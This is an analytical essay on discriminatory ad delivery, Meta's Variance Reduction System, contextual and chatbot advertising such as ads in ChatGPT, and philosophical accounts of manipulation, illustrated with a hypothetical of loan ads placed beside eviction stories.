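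Income is another large gap in federal discrimination law. If a platform shows worse offers to people with cheap phones, the law does not prohibit the difference in treatment based on wealth alone. A claimant would have to show that the system also disadvantaged a protected group and that the offers concerned something the law covers. Language is not itself a protected characteristic under these laws, but it can support such a claim because it is often closely tied to national origin.

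Discrimination law also gives little protection to people whose vulnerability is temporary. Grief, debt and a recent eviction can make a person easier to exploit, but none is a protected trait in the federal statutes or the EU directives.

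## Ways to correct skewed delivery and what they achieve

Meta first tried to make housing, job and credit ads fairer by removing information. After a settlement with civil rights organisations in 2019, it stopped these advertisers from targeting by age or sex. Later it began removing sensitive data from the models that predict who will respond to such ads in the United States and Canada. According to Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), the company looks for traits that users report in their profiles, inputs whose names suggest a protected trait, and the interest categories it had already withdrawn from advertisers.

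Removing these inputs does not remove skew, because other inputs still act as proxies for them. Suppose 300 of 1,000 men and 100 of 1,000 women visit pages about trucks, and these visitors are much more likely than others to apply for a driving job. If a system with no data on sex shows an ad for the job to those 400 visitors, 75% of the audience will be men. Engineers could delete the page visits too, but the model may find another input that correlates with sex. If they deleted every such input, the model would have little data left for its predictions.

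Removing sex from the data does not correct skew caused by competing advertisers' bids. Meta concedes that competition and differences in people's interests can affect who sees an ad even when the targeting and inputs look neutral. For example, it says women may express less interest in physics careers because they have fewer role models in the field.

Special Ad Audience, Meta's tool for finding people similar to an advertiser's customers, was an early test of this approach. Meta said the tool ignored age, sex and ZIP code, although the government alleged that it could take sex into account. Imana and colleagues cite an outside audit by Sapiezynski and others, who found that its audiences were still demographically biased.

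### How the Variance Reduction System adjusts bids

The Variance Reduction System (VRS) corrects the result instead of the inputs. Meta launched it for American housing ads in January 2023 and had extended it to job and credit ads by that October, according to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023). It applies to any ad that the advertiser declares to be in one of these categories. Meta also looks for undeclared ads in these categories and refuses to run them.

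1. **Estimate the delivered audience.** Once enough people have seen the ad, VRS counts its impressions by group. It takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surname and ZIP code. It then adds random noise to the counts by race, so that nobody can work out the estimated race of an individual.
2. **Compare it with the eligible audience.** Meta samples about 6,000 people who match the advertiser's targeting and have seen any ad on its platforms in the past 30 days. The gap between the two audiences is the measure of skew described earlier, which Meta calls variance.
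3. **Adjust the bid.** When the ad is about to enter an auction, a machine-learning model receives the latest skew and a numerical summary of the person who would see the ad. It then raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for that person.
4. **Repeat.** VRS keeps measuring and adjusting for as long as the campaign runs. In the tests by Imana and colleagues, it began to take effect after a few hours.

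The model that adjusts the bid does not receive the person's sex or race. It learned from past data which adjustments tend to reduce skew for which kinds of people. This presumably works only because the summary of each person contains proxies for sex and race, the same proxies that make deleting those traits ineffective.

In the earlier example, a job ad was worth 6 cents for a man and 4 cents for a woman, and a rival bid 5 cents for everyone. If VRS raises the job ad's bid for women by 30%, the bid rises to 5.2 cents and women see the ad too, which removes the gap between men and women. If VRS instead lowers the bid for men by 20%, the bid falls to 4.8 cents. This also removes the gap, but it helps nobody because men no longer see the ad either.

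### The settlement's targets

The settlement set targets for the share of housing ads that must stay within a set limit on skew. For example, the Justice Department announced that 91.7% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions had to have a skew by sex of no more than 10 percentage points by the end of 2023. The results below come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) and cover May to August 2024.

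| Skew of no more than | Target, ads with 300 or more impressions | Result | Target, ads with over 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points, sex | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| 5 points, sex | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| 10 points, estimated race | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| 5 points, estimated race | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays with the Justice Department's consent, recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied for each ad and got identical figures. It did not have the underlying records of who saw which ads, so it tested Meta's method on artificial data. Its report is good evidence that Meta calculated the results correctly, but weaker evidence that the totals were right.

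The targets also count ads instead of impressions, so an ad shown a million times counts the same as one shown 1,000 times. With a target of 81%, Meta may leave 19% of ads above the limit, and the settlement lets it choose which. To find out how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues examined almost 33,000 political ads, for which Meta publishes data on spending and audience size. The largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all impressions. If housing ads vary in size as much as political ads, Meta could meet the target while leaving nearly four fifths of impressions uncorrected. There is no evidence that it did this. Guidehouse could check, since Meta gives it the number of impressions for each ad.

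### What outside tests found

Imana and colleagues ran the first independent test of VRS in use. They needed pairs of identical ads, one with VRS and one without, but Meta doesn't let advertisers turn it on or off. So they took ads unrelated to housing and declared one copy of each as a housing ad. The ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product.

Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. The researchers sent the two copies to separate audiences so that the ads would not bid against each other, and ran each test on three pairs of audiences. With six ads and separate tests for sex and race, this made 36 pairs.

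VRS reduced racial skew. All 18 race tests had a skew of more than 10 percentage points without it, but with it all were below 10 points and 15 were below 5. The researchers knew each voter's race from public records, so they could tell that errors in Meta's racial estimates did not prevent the correction from working here. There was much less skew by sex to correct, because 15 of the 18 ads were within 5 points even without VRS.

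The researchers could not see the eligible audience, so they estimated its make-up from the average delivery of the VRS ads themselves. This is a weakness because it almost guarantees that VRS will look accurate. However, the make-up of the matched accounts gave nearly the same baseline.

On average, the ads with VRS reached 9.82% fewer people, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.02% more. Some of this may not be due to VRS. Declaring an ad as housing should also remove the sensitive inputs from Meta's prediction models, and worse predictions could make an ad more expensive to deliver. The figures therefore measure the combined effect of everything Meta does to housing ads. This is the effect a housing advertiser cares about, but it may overstate the effect of adjusting the bids alone.

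The hair product ad would normally have gone mostly to Black women. VRS showed it to fewer Black people and fewer women, as intended, but in four of six comparisons it also showed it to fewer white people or fewer men. Those four comparisons are examples, from real ads, of the levelling down that philosophers object to.

VRS was also much weaker where no court required it. The researchers declared the hair ad as a job ad and as a credit ad, and compared the audiences:

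| How the researchers declared the ad | Black share of impressions |
|---|---|
| No special category | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

This test covered only one ad and three audiences, but it suggests that Meta's voluntary extension of VRS to job and credit ads did little to reduce skew. It is also further evidence against relying on removing data, since most of the skew remained even though Meta said it was taking the sensitive inputs out of its models for job and credit ads as well.

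### Equal impressions, unequal numbers of people

Imana and colleagues mainly object that the settlement counts impressions instead of people. Suppose 500 men see a housing ad once each and 50 women see it ten times each. Men and women each receive 500 impressions, so if the eligible audience is also half men and half women, the measured skew is zero and the ad passes, even though 91% of the people who saw it are men.

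Seeing an ad several times may make a person more likely to respond, but showing it ten times to one woman is a poor substitute for showing it once to each of ten women. Imana and colleagues argue that the settlement would not stop VRS from repeating ads to the same people in this way, though they did not show that it does so. They recommend measuring skew by the number of people reached.

Ebadolahi (2025) makes the same demand in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a guide for lawyers and enforcement agencies. She also objects that VRS covers only sex and race, and checks each separately. An ad shown only to Black men and white women, in equal numbers, could pass both tests without reaching any Black women or white men.

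### Who pays for a constraint in the auction

VRS is one way to put a fairness rule inside an auction. Any such rule costs somebody money if it makes the platform pass over the highest bid. To see who pays, suppose the job ad is still worth 6 cents for a man and 4 cents for a woman, but the rival now bids 5.5 cents for everyone. There are 1,000 men and 1,000 women, each person sees one ad, and the winner pays what it bid.

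| Rule | Men who see the job ad | Women who see the job ad | Platform's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1,000 | 0 | $115 |
| Equal delivery, job ad shown to nobody | 0 | 0 | $110 |
| Equal delivery, total held at 1,000 | 500 | 500 | $105 |
| Equal delivery, job ad shown to everybody | 1,000 | 1,000 | $100 |

A platform that must deliver the job ad equally, but is otherwise free to maximise its revenue, will show it to nobody, so men lose the ad without any gain for women. Baumann and colleagues found a milder form of this levelling down in their simulations and prevented it by holding the total number of impressions fixed. The settlement with Meta contains no such rule.

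Holding the total at 1,000 costs $10 in this example, and the platform can decide who pays. If it accepts the employer's 4 cents for each of the 500 women, the platform loses $10. If it raises the employer's bid for those women to 5.5 cents, as VRS might, the employer pays $7.50 more than the impressions are worth to it and the platform loses $2.50. An employer on a fixed budget would then reach fewer people. Imana and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested VRS, and they suggest changing how Meta scores or prices these ads so that Meta shares the cost.

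Making advertisers pay could also drive some of them away, a risk for which Imana and colleagues cite work by Peysakhovich and others. Losing job and housing advertisers would work against the purpose of the rule, which is to let more people see their ads. Leaving the correction to each advertiser does not work either, because delivery depends on how the bids combine and can be unfair even when every advertiser bids fairly.

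### Whether VRS outlasted court oversight

The Justice Department said in 2023 that Meta would be under court oversight through 27 June 2026. Neither Meta nor the government appears to have said publicly whether VRS kept running after that date.

The special categories that trigger VRS still existed in July 2026. On 29 July, *Introducing Graph API v26.0 and Marketing API v26.0* (Farah and Jain, 2026) announced new settings for housing, employment and financial ads on Meta, but it does not mention VRS. Declaring one of these categories also limits an advertiser's targeting, so Meta would have a use for them even if it had switched VRS off. Austin's page still described VRS as running that July, but its last dated update is from December 2023, so Meta may not have revised it since.

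If VRS still runs, it is now voluntary for housing ads too, unless Meta has made a new commitment. The weak results for job and credit ads are probably the best guide to what that could mean for housing ads. Anyone with an advertising account could check by repeating the test with the hair product ad, at $40 a pair.

### Splitting the budget

Advertisers can sometimes correct skew themselves by budget splitting, which means replacing one campaign with several, each with its own budget and aimed at one group. The delivery system otherwise works as before, but it can no longer move money between groups.

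Imana and colleagues compared splitting the budget with VRS in another 36 tests. They ran one $20 campaign with VRS against four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the large majority of tests, splitting the budget reached more people in every group for the same money. Fairer delivery therefore does not have to cost as much as it does with VRS. However, they did not compare splitting with an ordinary campaign that has no correction.

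Corpus and Koenecke made the second comparison using the state agency's Google campaign for people starting businesses. The agency wanted an even split between men and women. It ran one version of the campaign to get as many clicks as possible and another to get conversions, which were further clicks on useful links within the website.

Splitting ads by gender is less simple on Google because it labels some users' gender as unknown. These users are more likely to be poor or non-binary, according to research that Corpus and Koenecke cite, and a public agency has good reason not to exclude them. Advertisers cannot target them separately, but can target them together with men or with women.

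Corpus and Koenecke therefore used four campaigns, which ran in alternating pairs for six weeks in early 2025. In one pair, one campaign targeted only women and the other targeted men and users of unknown gender. In the other pair, one campaign targeted only men and the other targeted women and users of unknown gender. Alternating the pairs kept the agency from bidding against itself. The campaigns for women and the campaigns for men each received half of the budget.

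The table gives men's share among users whose gender Google had inferred, with 99% confidence intervals in brackets where Corpus and Koenecke state them.

| Campaign and measure | Original campaign | One gender | One gender plus unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks: impressions | 55.0% (54.8–55.4) | 52.2% (51.0–53.4) | 54.7% (53.3–56.1) |
| Clicks: spending | 56.3% (55.0–57.6) | 49.9% | 53.2% (49.5–56.8) |
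| Conversions: impressions | 48.6% (48.0–49.1) | 52.6% (50.8–54.3) | 49.4% (47.8–51.1) |

In the campaign that sought clicks, targeting one gender at a time removed about half of the skew in impressions, but the version that included unknown users removed almost none. The interval around that version's 54.7% excludes an even split but includes the original 55.0%, so the test does not show that it improved delivery. At the scale of the original campaign, that version would have reached about 400 more women, compared with over 4,000 for the campaigns that left unknown users out.

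Spending looks more balanced in the version with unknown users, at 53.2% compared with the original 56.3%. Corpus and Koenecke conclude that this version "enforces parity in spend" because the interval around 53.2% includes 50%, but that interval also includes 56.3%. Under their rule, a campaign counts as equal if its interval includes 50%. Short tests produce wide intervals, so a brief campaign can pass more easily than a long one like the original, which ran for 31 weeks.

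In the single-gender campaigns, equal spending did not produce equal delivery. Men accounted for 49.9% of the spending but 52.2% of the impressions, which implies that an impression for a woman cost about 10% more. If that difference had stayed the same, the agency would have needed to spend about 52% of the money on women to reach both equally. The conversion campaign had originally leaned slightly towards women, and splitting its budget equally tilted delivery towards men instead. An advertiser that splits its budget therefore has to keep checking prices and moving money between the campaigns.

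Splitting also made the ads more expensive. The cost of 1,000 impressions was lowest in the original campaign and highest when each campaign targeted a single gender. When the split campaigns also included users of unknown gender, the cost was between the two, and the price difference between men and women shrank. This is consistent with Imana and colleagues, because splitting a budget can cost less than VRS but more than doing nothing. However, the new campaigns ran at a different time of year from the original, and Google's software had only six weeks to learn from them, so some of the changes in cost and delivery may not be due to the split.

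Advertisers cannot use this method where the law is strictest. Platforms do not let American advertisers target housing, job or credit ads by sex, so an employer that wanted to reach men and women equally could not set up the separate campaigns it requires. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split the budgets itself, using the estimates of sex and race that it already makes for VRS. Meta would then be deliberately sorting housing audiences by race, which the government treated as disparate treatment when it sued Meta in 2022. Meta would probably want a court's approval first, as it had for VRS.

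## What the surrounding content tells an advertising system

VRS and budget splitting change who sees an ad, but they don't account for what a person is reading when the ad appears. An advertising system can also learn from the surrounding content, because the same ad works better beside some content than other content. In their survey of the research, Häglund and Björklund consider how well the topic fits the ad, the emotional tone of the content, and how involved the reader is in it.

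### Topic, tone and involvement

In 1990 the marketing researcher Youjae Yi showed people an article together with an ad that stressed a car's size. According to Häglund and Björklund, people who read about air travel safety tended to associate the car's size with safety, while those who read about oil entrepreneurs associated it with poor fuel economy. The article also affected their attitude to the brand and intention to buy.

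Psychologists call this priming. The article brings certain ideas to mind, and readers use them to interpret whatever comes next. Both thoughts about a large car are reasonable, and the ad was the same each time, so an advertiser could benefit from appearing beside the right article without saying anything false. *The Effects of Contextual Priming in Print Advertisements* (Yi, 1990), another paper from the same year, reports two experiments on ambiguous product information whose results supported this idea.

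Matching an ad to the topic of a page can also help an advertiser without changing how anybody sees the product. People who read about trail running are more likely than most to want a tent. Researchers have found that ads on blogs, news sites and social media have higher click rates when they match the surrounding topic. But it is impossible to tell from a click whether the article made the tent look better or attracted people who already wanted one.

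The effect of a topic may also change with time. Shen and Chen (2007), in *Contextual priming and applicability*, found that the context's immediate effect depended on how well the context fitted the advertised brand. After a delay, the context affected people's opinions of the ad and the brand whether it fitted or not.

Studies disagree about how the tone of surrounding content affects people's response to an ad. Several studies of print and television found that cheerful content improves people's attitude to an ad and their intention to buy. Others found a similar benefit when the ad and the content matched in tone, even if both were negative. A low mood can also make people harder to persuade. In an experiment by Shapiro, Macinnis and Park, people judged a restaurant ad more critically after a radio segment that dampened their mood.

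People absorbed in a television programme remember more of the ads, while people absorbed in a magazine remember fewer. One proposed explanation is that a television ad interrupts the programme, whereas a reader can ignore an ad printed beside a good article. If that is right, ads in a video feed such as TikTok's should work more like television ads.

Much of this research is old and concerns print or television, so it is little help in predicting how a loan ad would perform beside a sad news story online. A self-optimising system does not need that prediction, because it can try the ad in thousands of places and count the sales.

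### How software analyses content

Early contextual systems matched keywords, which were often misleading. An advertiser of childcare products might choose the keyword "family", which also appears in articles about domestic abuse. Publishers' own labels can be just as crude. News stories labelled "leadership" are often about leaders who failed, because failure is newsworthy.

Topic models use all the words in an article. Latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard topic model, treats each article as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words with different probabilities. It might describe one article as 70% housing and 30% courts, with "tenant" and "rent" as likely words in the housing topic. Neural networks trained on large collections of documents can also recognise themes with no obvious keywords, such as "self-fulfilment". Another method, clustering, groups similar articles without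 naming the groups. Häglund and Björklund suggest that one cluster might turn out to suit ads for household services and another to suit ads for bank loans.

Other software estimates the tone of content and labels it, for example as "serious" or "hopeful". Engineers increasingly apply these methods to images, video and sound as well as text. YouTube Music, for example, has let advertisers choose songs by mood. A system can also estimate how involved people are from how long they spend on a page or how fast they scroll.

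Some categories describe the reader's likely state instead of the content. *The New York Times* has let advertisers choose stories by the motivation readers feel after reading them, such as "make a healthy change" or "donate to a cause". Large language models make such categories easier to create. An advertiser can ask a model which of several labels best fits an article, and the labels could include "the reader may be short of money" as easily as "personal finance".

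Häglund and Björklund estimate from 2023 figures that classifying a 750-word article with a leading language model costs a few cents and takes about a minute. That is far too slow for an auction that lasts a fraction of a second, but the software can classify each article once and store the result. If classifying an article costs 3 cents and the result is used in 1,000 auctions, the analysis costs 0.003 cents per auction.

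### A harmful pairing that nobody chose

Häglund and Björklund describe a hypothetical case of ads beside articles about forced evictions. They don't name a product or give figures, so the loan and the numbers below are only an illustration.

Suppose a lender earns $40 from each loan it sells online and sets an automated system to get as many sales as its budget allows. Across all articles, 0.1% of ad impressions lead to a sale, so an impression is worth $40 × 0.1%, or 4 cents. Beside articles about eviction, the rate is 0.5%, so an impression there is worth 20 cents.

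The system can discover the difference cheaply. In 1,000 impressions beside ordinary articles it would expect one sale, and chance would produce five or more only about once in 270 such batches. Five sales from the first 1,000 impressions beside the eviction articles would therefore be a strong signal, and the system would raise its bid from 4 cents towards 20. If an impression costs 3 cents everywhere, a $90 budget buys 3,000 of them:

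| Where the loan ad appears | Sale rate | Value of an impression | Sales from $90 | Lender's income | Cost per sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across all articles | 0.1% | 4 cents | 3 | $120 | $30 |
| Beside articles on eviction | 0.5% | 20 cents | 15 | $600 | $6 |

The system then shifts the lender's budget to the eviction articles until it has spent the money or filled the available pages. Nobody at the lender chose this. The lender would see that a sale now costs a fifth as much as before. The word "eviction" may not appear in any record. If the system clusters articles without naming the groups, an engineer would see only that ads in one numbered cluster sell loans unusually well.

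Most readers of these articles are probably not about to lose their homes. Suppose one in 20 is, and the others buy loans at the usual rate of 0.1%. For the average to reach 0.5%, about 8% of the readers facing eviction would have to take the loan. These borrowers would account for roughly four fifths of the sales, although the system pays the same for every reader because it cannot tell which ones face eviction.

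Existing filters may not prevent this. Advertisers commonly use content analysis to avoid pages about war, violence or other subjects that might damage their brand, but a lender that profits from advertising beside eviction stories has no reason to avoid them. If other companies avoid those pages, the lender may even pay less for the space.

The system could learn in the same way to show a helpful ad beside the eviction article, such as one for free legal advice. But a charity that could afford only 10 cents for the impression would lose to the lender's bid of 20 cents.

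Loans might not sell better beside such articles. People in a low mood may judge the offer more critically, as they did with the restaurant ad, and the system would then learn to avoid those pages. Either way, the system will show the ad where it sells more loans. It is also unclear whether the lender's ad would count as manipulation, since some of these readers may want a loan and benefit from one.

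### Whether contextual advertising is fairer and more private

Contextual advertising appeals to companies that want to stop tracking people. If a system chooses ads using only the page's content, everyone who opens the page has the same chance of seeing a given ad. Reading about eviction once will not cause a tenant to see loan ads for the next month.

Equal treatment on each page can still produce a skewed audience overall, because different groups read different things. Suppose a job ad runs equally often beside car reviews, whose readers are 80% men, and recipes, whose readers are 30% men. Its audience is 55% men. If the system finds that the ad gets slightly more clicks beside the car reviews and moves the whole budget there, the audience becomes 80% men, although the system has no data on anyone's sex.

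Content can be a proxy for other traits in the same way. Articles about pensions have mostly older readers, and a newspaper for a Black community has mostly Black readers. Some pages suggest something sensitive about the individual. For example, someone reading a guide to injecting insulin may have diabetes. There is little field evidence on this, but Wu's experiments with job ads on Google are consistent with it, since placement had more influence than anything else Wu tested on whether men or women saw the ads.

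Häglund and Björklund expect contextual advertising to discriminate less than personalised advertising, provided that advertisers avoid content whose readers are mostly of one age, sex or race. That is plausible when a person picks the pages, but less so when a system searches for the pages that perform best, because there may be no one checking who reads them. But an advertiser that receives a list of pages can at least find out who their readers are, which is easier than inspecting a model trained on millions of personal profiles.

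Ads can also change who the content seems to be for. In another of Häglund and Björklund's examples, a gender-neutral article about car repair seems meant for men when the ads around it show only men using tools.

The privacy advantage disappears if the advertiser combines the page's content with a profile of the reader, and advertisers have a financial incentive to do so. Lu, Zhao and Xue identified likely car buyers from their browsing history and found that they were twice as likely to click on a car ad on a car website as on an unrelated one. In 2022 Häglund and Björklund warned that combining the two kinds of data creates severe privacy risks, because the advertiser knows both who the reader is and what they are reading. The 2024 version of their paper instead recommends combining context with less intrusive data, such as a broad interest in rock music.

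Measuring an ad's results can involve tracking people even when the ad was chosen by context alone. To learn that loans sell well beside eviction articles, the system has to connect each sale with the page where the buyer saw the ad. Häglund and Björklund point out that many newer ways of measuring ads rely on cookies that track people across sites. A lender could then have a record of which borrowers saw its ad beside a story about eviction, even though it used no profile to reach them.

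### What a conversation reveals

An article about eviction is the same for everyone who opens it, but a person who asks an AI assistant about eviction may say that their own landlord is trying to evict them, that they owe two months' rent and that the hearing is on Friday. Follow-up questions can add details, such as whether relatives have already refused to help.

In the loan example, about 8% of the readers facing eviction would take the loan, but the system could not tell which readers were facing eviction. If a conversation revealed this, and these readers took the loan at the same rate, showing the ad to one of them would be worth about $3.24, compared with 20 cents per impression before. The system could then bid 16 times as much for them and spend nothing on readers who were only interested in housing policy.

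A conversation can still mislead a system, because the person may be a law student, a novelist or a worried friend. But the system can check its guess against everything else the person has typed, which it cannot do with an article that somebody else wrote.

### How ChatGPT chooses its ads

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The company says 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. Only those on the Free and Go plans may see ads, and OpenAI excludes accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18.

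According to OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, the system considers the conversation's context and intent, the ad's text and landing page, and "context hints" from the advertiser. A hint describes conversations in which the product might be relevant. Unlike a traditional search keyword, it does not have to match the user's words exactly, and it does not guarantee that the ad will appear.

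EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's ads are selected. Software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its meaning) and uses them to find possible ads. A language model also interprets the chat and nominates candidates. The system then checks the ads for relevance, likely engagement, compliance with OpenAI's rules and the advertiser's remaining budget. An auction decides which ad appears and its price, and a last check can drop an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late. A language model therefore now interprets the context while the user waits, which Häglund and Björklund's figures had suggested was impractical for ordinary web auctions.

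OpenAI describes the auction as "relevance-weighted" and "second-price" but gives no formula. Such auctions typically multiply each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. Suppose a lender bids $5 per click with a relevance of 0.4, and a legal service bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8. Their scores are 2.0 and 2.4, so the legal service wins and pays 2.0 ÷ 0.8, or $2.50 per click. But OpenAI says it also selects ads on expected outcomes, which could raise the lender's score if desperate people are more likely to click on the loan ad.

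Advertisers can also ask the system to optimise for purchases or other conversions. By 31 August 2026 OpenAI reported that most campaigns used pay-per-click or outcome-optimised bidding. The system could therefore learn pairings like that of loan ads with eviction articles, but from much more detailed context.

The system can change the ad as well as choose it. MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) reported that OpenAI can automatically modify headlines, resize images or translate text to make ads more relevant.

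### Labels, settings and sensitive chats

ChatGPT's ads normally appear below an answer, labelled and visibly separated from it. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) also announced an ad format with pictures, initially for use while a user waits for ChatGPT to generate an image. The label identifies the ad as paid, but users have to open a menu and select "About this ad" to find out why it appeared.

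OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. The two run on separate systems, and by default ChatGPT cannot see which ad appears below its reply. But its replies can influence the ads, because OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* includes them among the signals for personalised ads. If ChatGPT mentions a short-term loan as one option for paying the rent, that reply could help match a lender's ad to the conversation.

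With personalisation on, OpenAI can also use past chats, saved memories and the user's reactions to earlier ads. This combines context with a profile built partly from what the user has told the assistant. Advertisers receive only totals such as views and clicks, not the chats. OpenAI did not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

OpenAI can still use the current chat to choose ads when a user turns personalisation off. To avoid this, the user can pay for an ad-free plan, use a temporary chat, or accept fewer free messages and lose some tools, such as image generation.

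OpenAI also keeps ads away from sensitive topics, giving personal health, mental health and politics as examples. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), a news summary of the company's October announcement, adds that the safeguards help keep ads out of "emotionally vulnerable" contexts. That could cover a tenant afraid of losing their home, but neither description mentions debt or eviction, and financial companies can advertise if they meet OpenAI's criteria.

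*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, questions whether a language model can reliably pick out sensitive topics among billions of personal questions. Even a filter that missed only 1% of 10 million sensitive chats could let ads appear in 100,000 of them. A topic filter would also have trouble with a question like "how fast can I get $800?", which names no sensitive subject but may come from somebody in serious trouble.

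In September 2026 OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let a user who clicks an ad talk to an AI agent that a business has paid for. According to OpenAI's help page, a user who messages an advertiser through an ad shares only the messages they send it directly. Those messages may still be quite revealing, since they are part of a conversation about a purchase.

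### Ads in Google's assistants

Google already shows ads in AI Mode, which answers search queries with generated text. In October, Sood (2026) reported in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* that Google was extending them to ten more countries and promising clear labels to set them apart from ordinary recommendations. Google also introduced ads on follow-up questions in the United States, so someone who asks about laptops and then adds that they have only $300 could see an ad after both questions. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode Multiturn Ads*, found the follow-up ads live in early November.

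Google may also put ads in Gemini, its separate chatbot. In January 2026 Google said it had no current plans for ads in the Gemini app, according to *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026). By December its AI division was hiring an engineering director to develop them. *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) reported that the listing described using context from several messages in a chat to match people with ads.

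## When the use of context is manipulation

A tenant who tells a chatbot about her eviction hearing on Friday might see an ad for a free lawyer or an ad for an expensive loan. Both advertisers would be using her trouble to reach her, but the lawyer's ad isn't manipulative, so using someone's trouble can't by itself make an ad manipulative. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about what does. The hardest cases for them are influence that people are fully aware of and influence by systems that have no intentions.

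### Persuasion, coercion, deception and manipulation

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) illustrate the differences between persuasion, coercion and deception with a car dealership manager who wants her sales staff to work late. If she argues that customers shop later in summer, so late shifts would earn more commission, she is persuading them, because she gives reasons they can weigh. Offering overtime pay is also persuasion, as long as they can comfortably refuse it. If she threatens to fire anyone who goes home, she is coercing them, because she leaves them only one acceptable option. If she makes that threat without the power to carry it out, she is deceiving them. Posting the summer opening hours on the wall would only inform them.

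A person can manipulate someone without lying or taking away any of their options. The manager manipulates a salesman if she knows he feels guilty about an unrelated mistake and casually mentions it just before asking him to stay. People can also manipulate others by telling them true facts. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who keeps another person off a plane by talking about recent crashes.

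Ads seldom coerce anyone, since people can usually scroll past them. A loan ad informs readers if it states the total cost, and deceives them if it promises "no fees" when the lender charges fees. It is harder to judge an ad that contains nothing false but works mainly because of the state the reader is in.

### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, where the person does not know what is steering her decision and could not easily find out. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness in how people decide, and the more closely they target one person's weakness, the more worrying it is. Influence only has to be hidden to count as manipulation on this account, although their *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) makes exploiting weaknesses part of the definition of online manipulation. The idea remains influential. For example, *DISARM-ing the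 Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user cannot see.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that it is unclear what has to be hidden. Smokers don't know the psychology behind the graphic warnings on cigarette packets, yet few people would call the warnings manipulative. Susser and colleagues reply that smokers can reasonably assume the government wants them to stop. If the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the warnings so that smokers would drink instead, that assumption would be false and the influence would be hidden.

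By this reasoning, a label does not always make an ad transparent. The tenant can see from the label that somebody paid for the chatbot's ad, but she may still assume that it appeared because it suits her question, when in fact the system selected it because people as worried as she is rarely compare prices.

Susser and colleagues apply the account to a 2017 newspaper report that a leaked Facebook document described how advertisers could reach teenagers when they felt "worthless" or "insecure". Facebook called the report misleading and denied offering tools to target people in this way. Susser and colleagues have no doubt that the practice, as reported, is manipulative, and say the only question is whether Facebook engaged in it.

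Guilt trips are the main difficulty for the view that manipulation must be hidden, because the target often knows what is going on. A loan ad that tells a frightened tenant "your children deserve a home" is just as open. Susser and colleagues answer that open pressure either leaves people no real choice, which makes it coercion, or moves them with bad reasons, which makes it poor persuasion. Excluding such cases is a serious weakness of the definition, since most people would call the ad manipulative even if the tenant saw through it.

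Hidden influence can also be harmless. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, mentions a nurse who helps with an operation without the patient noticing. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, treat covertness as a good but imperfect proxy for manipulation, which seems about right.

### Influence that subverts reason

On other accounts, whether an influence is manipulative depends on what it does to a person's reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains why this idea is hard to state well. If manipulation has to bypass reasoning altogether, as people imagine subliminal messages do, then guilt trips don't count and hardly any ads do. But if any non-rational influence counts, then so do dressing up for a job interview and using frightening pictures to discourage texting while driving.

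The philosopher Massimo Renzo has a more promising version, in which a manipulator uses people's reasoning but intentionally interferes with their efforts to respond to the reasons they have. Robert Noggle's earlier account explains how that might happen. A manipulator tries to give someone a false belief or an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or to make them focus too much on something that matters little. A truthful loan ad could do the last of these by drawing an anxious reader's attention to how quickly the money arrives and away from what the loan costs. A lawyer's ad that reminds the tenant of her hearing also uses her fear, but the fear fits the facts and the ad points her towards something that could help.

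Pressure is hard to classify. Suppose an app interrupts somebody every hour with an offer until he pays $3 to make it stop. He believes nothing false and reasons well, and $3 may be a sensible price for some peace. Many people would still say the app manipulated him.

### Firms that look for each consumer's lapses

In 1999, the legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar used the term "market manipulation" for the way companies gain by exploiting consumers' predictable mistakes, such as seeing $9.99 as closer to $9 than to $10. They argued that competition rewards this, because a firm that refuses to do it may lose out to rivals that do. Calo (2014) adds in *Digital Market Manipulation* that digital firms can discover an individual's weaknesses, reach that person at any moment, and even trigger those weaknesses.

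One of Calo's examples is a marketing study that claimed women feel less attractive on Monday mornings and advised companies to sell beauty products at these "prime vulnerability moments". Another is an imagined doughnut shop that texts an obese man who is trying not to snack, when he is least likely to resist. Calo refers to research suggesting that willpower runs down during the day. Large replication studies have since found little or no such effect, but people have weak moments for many other reasons. Unlike sweets beside a shop's till, which every customer passes, the text targets one man when his resistance is lowest.

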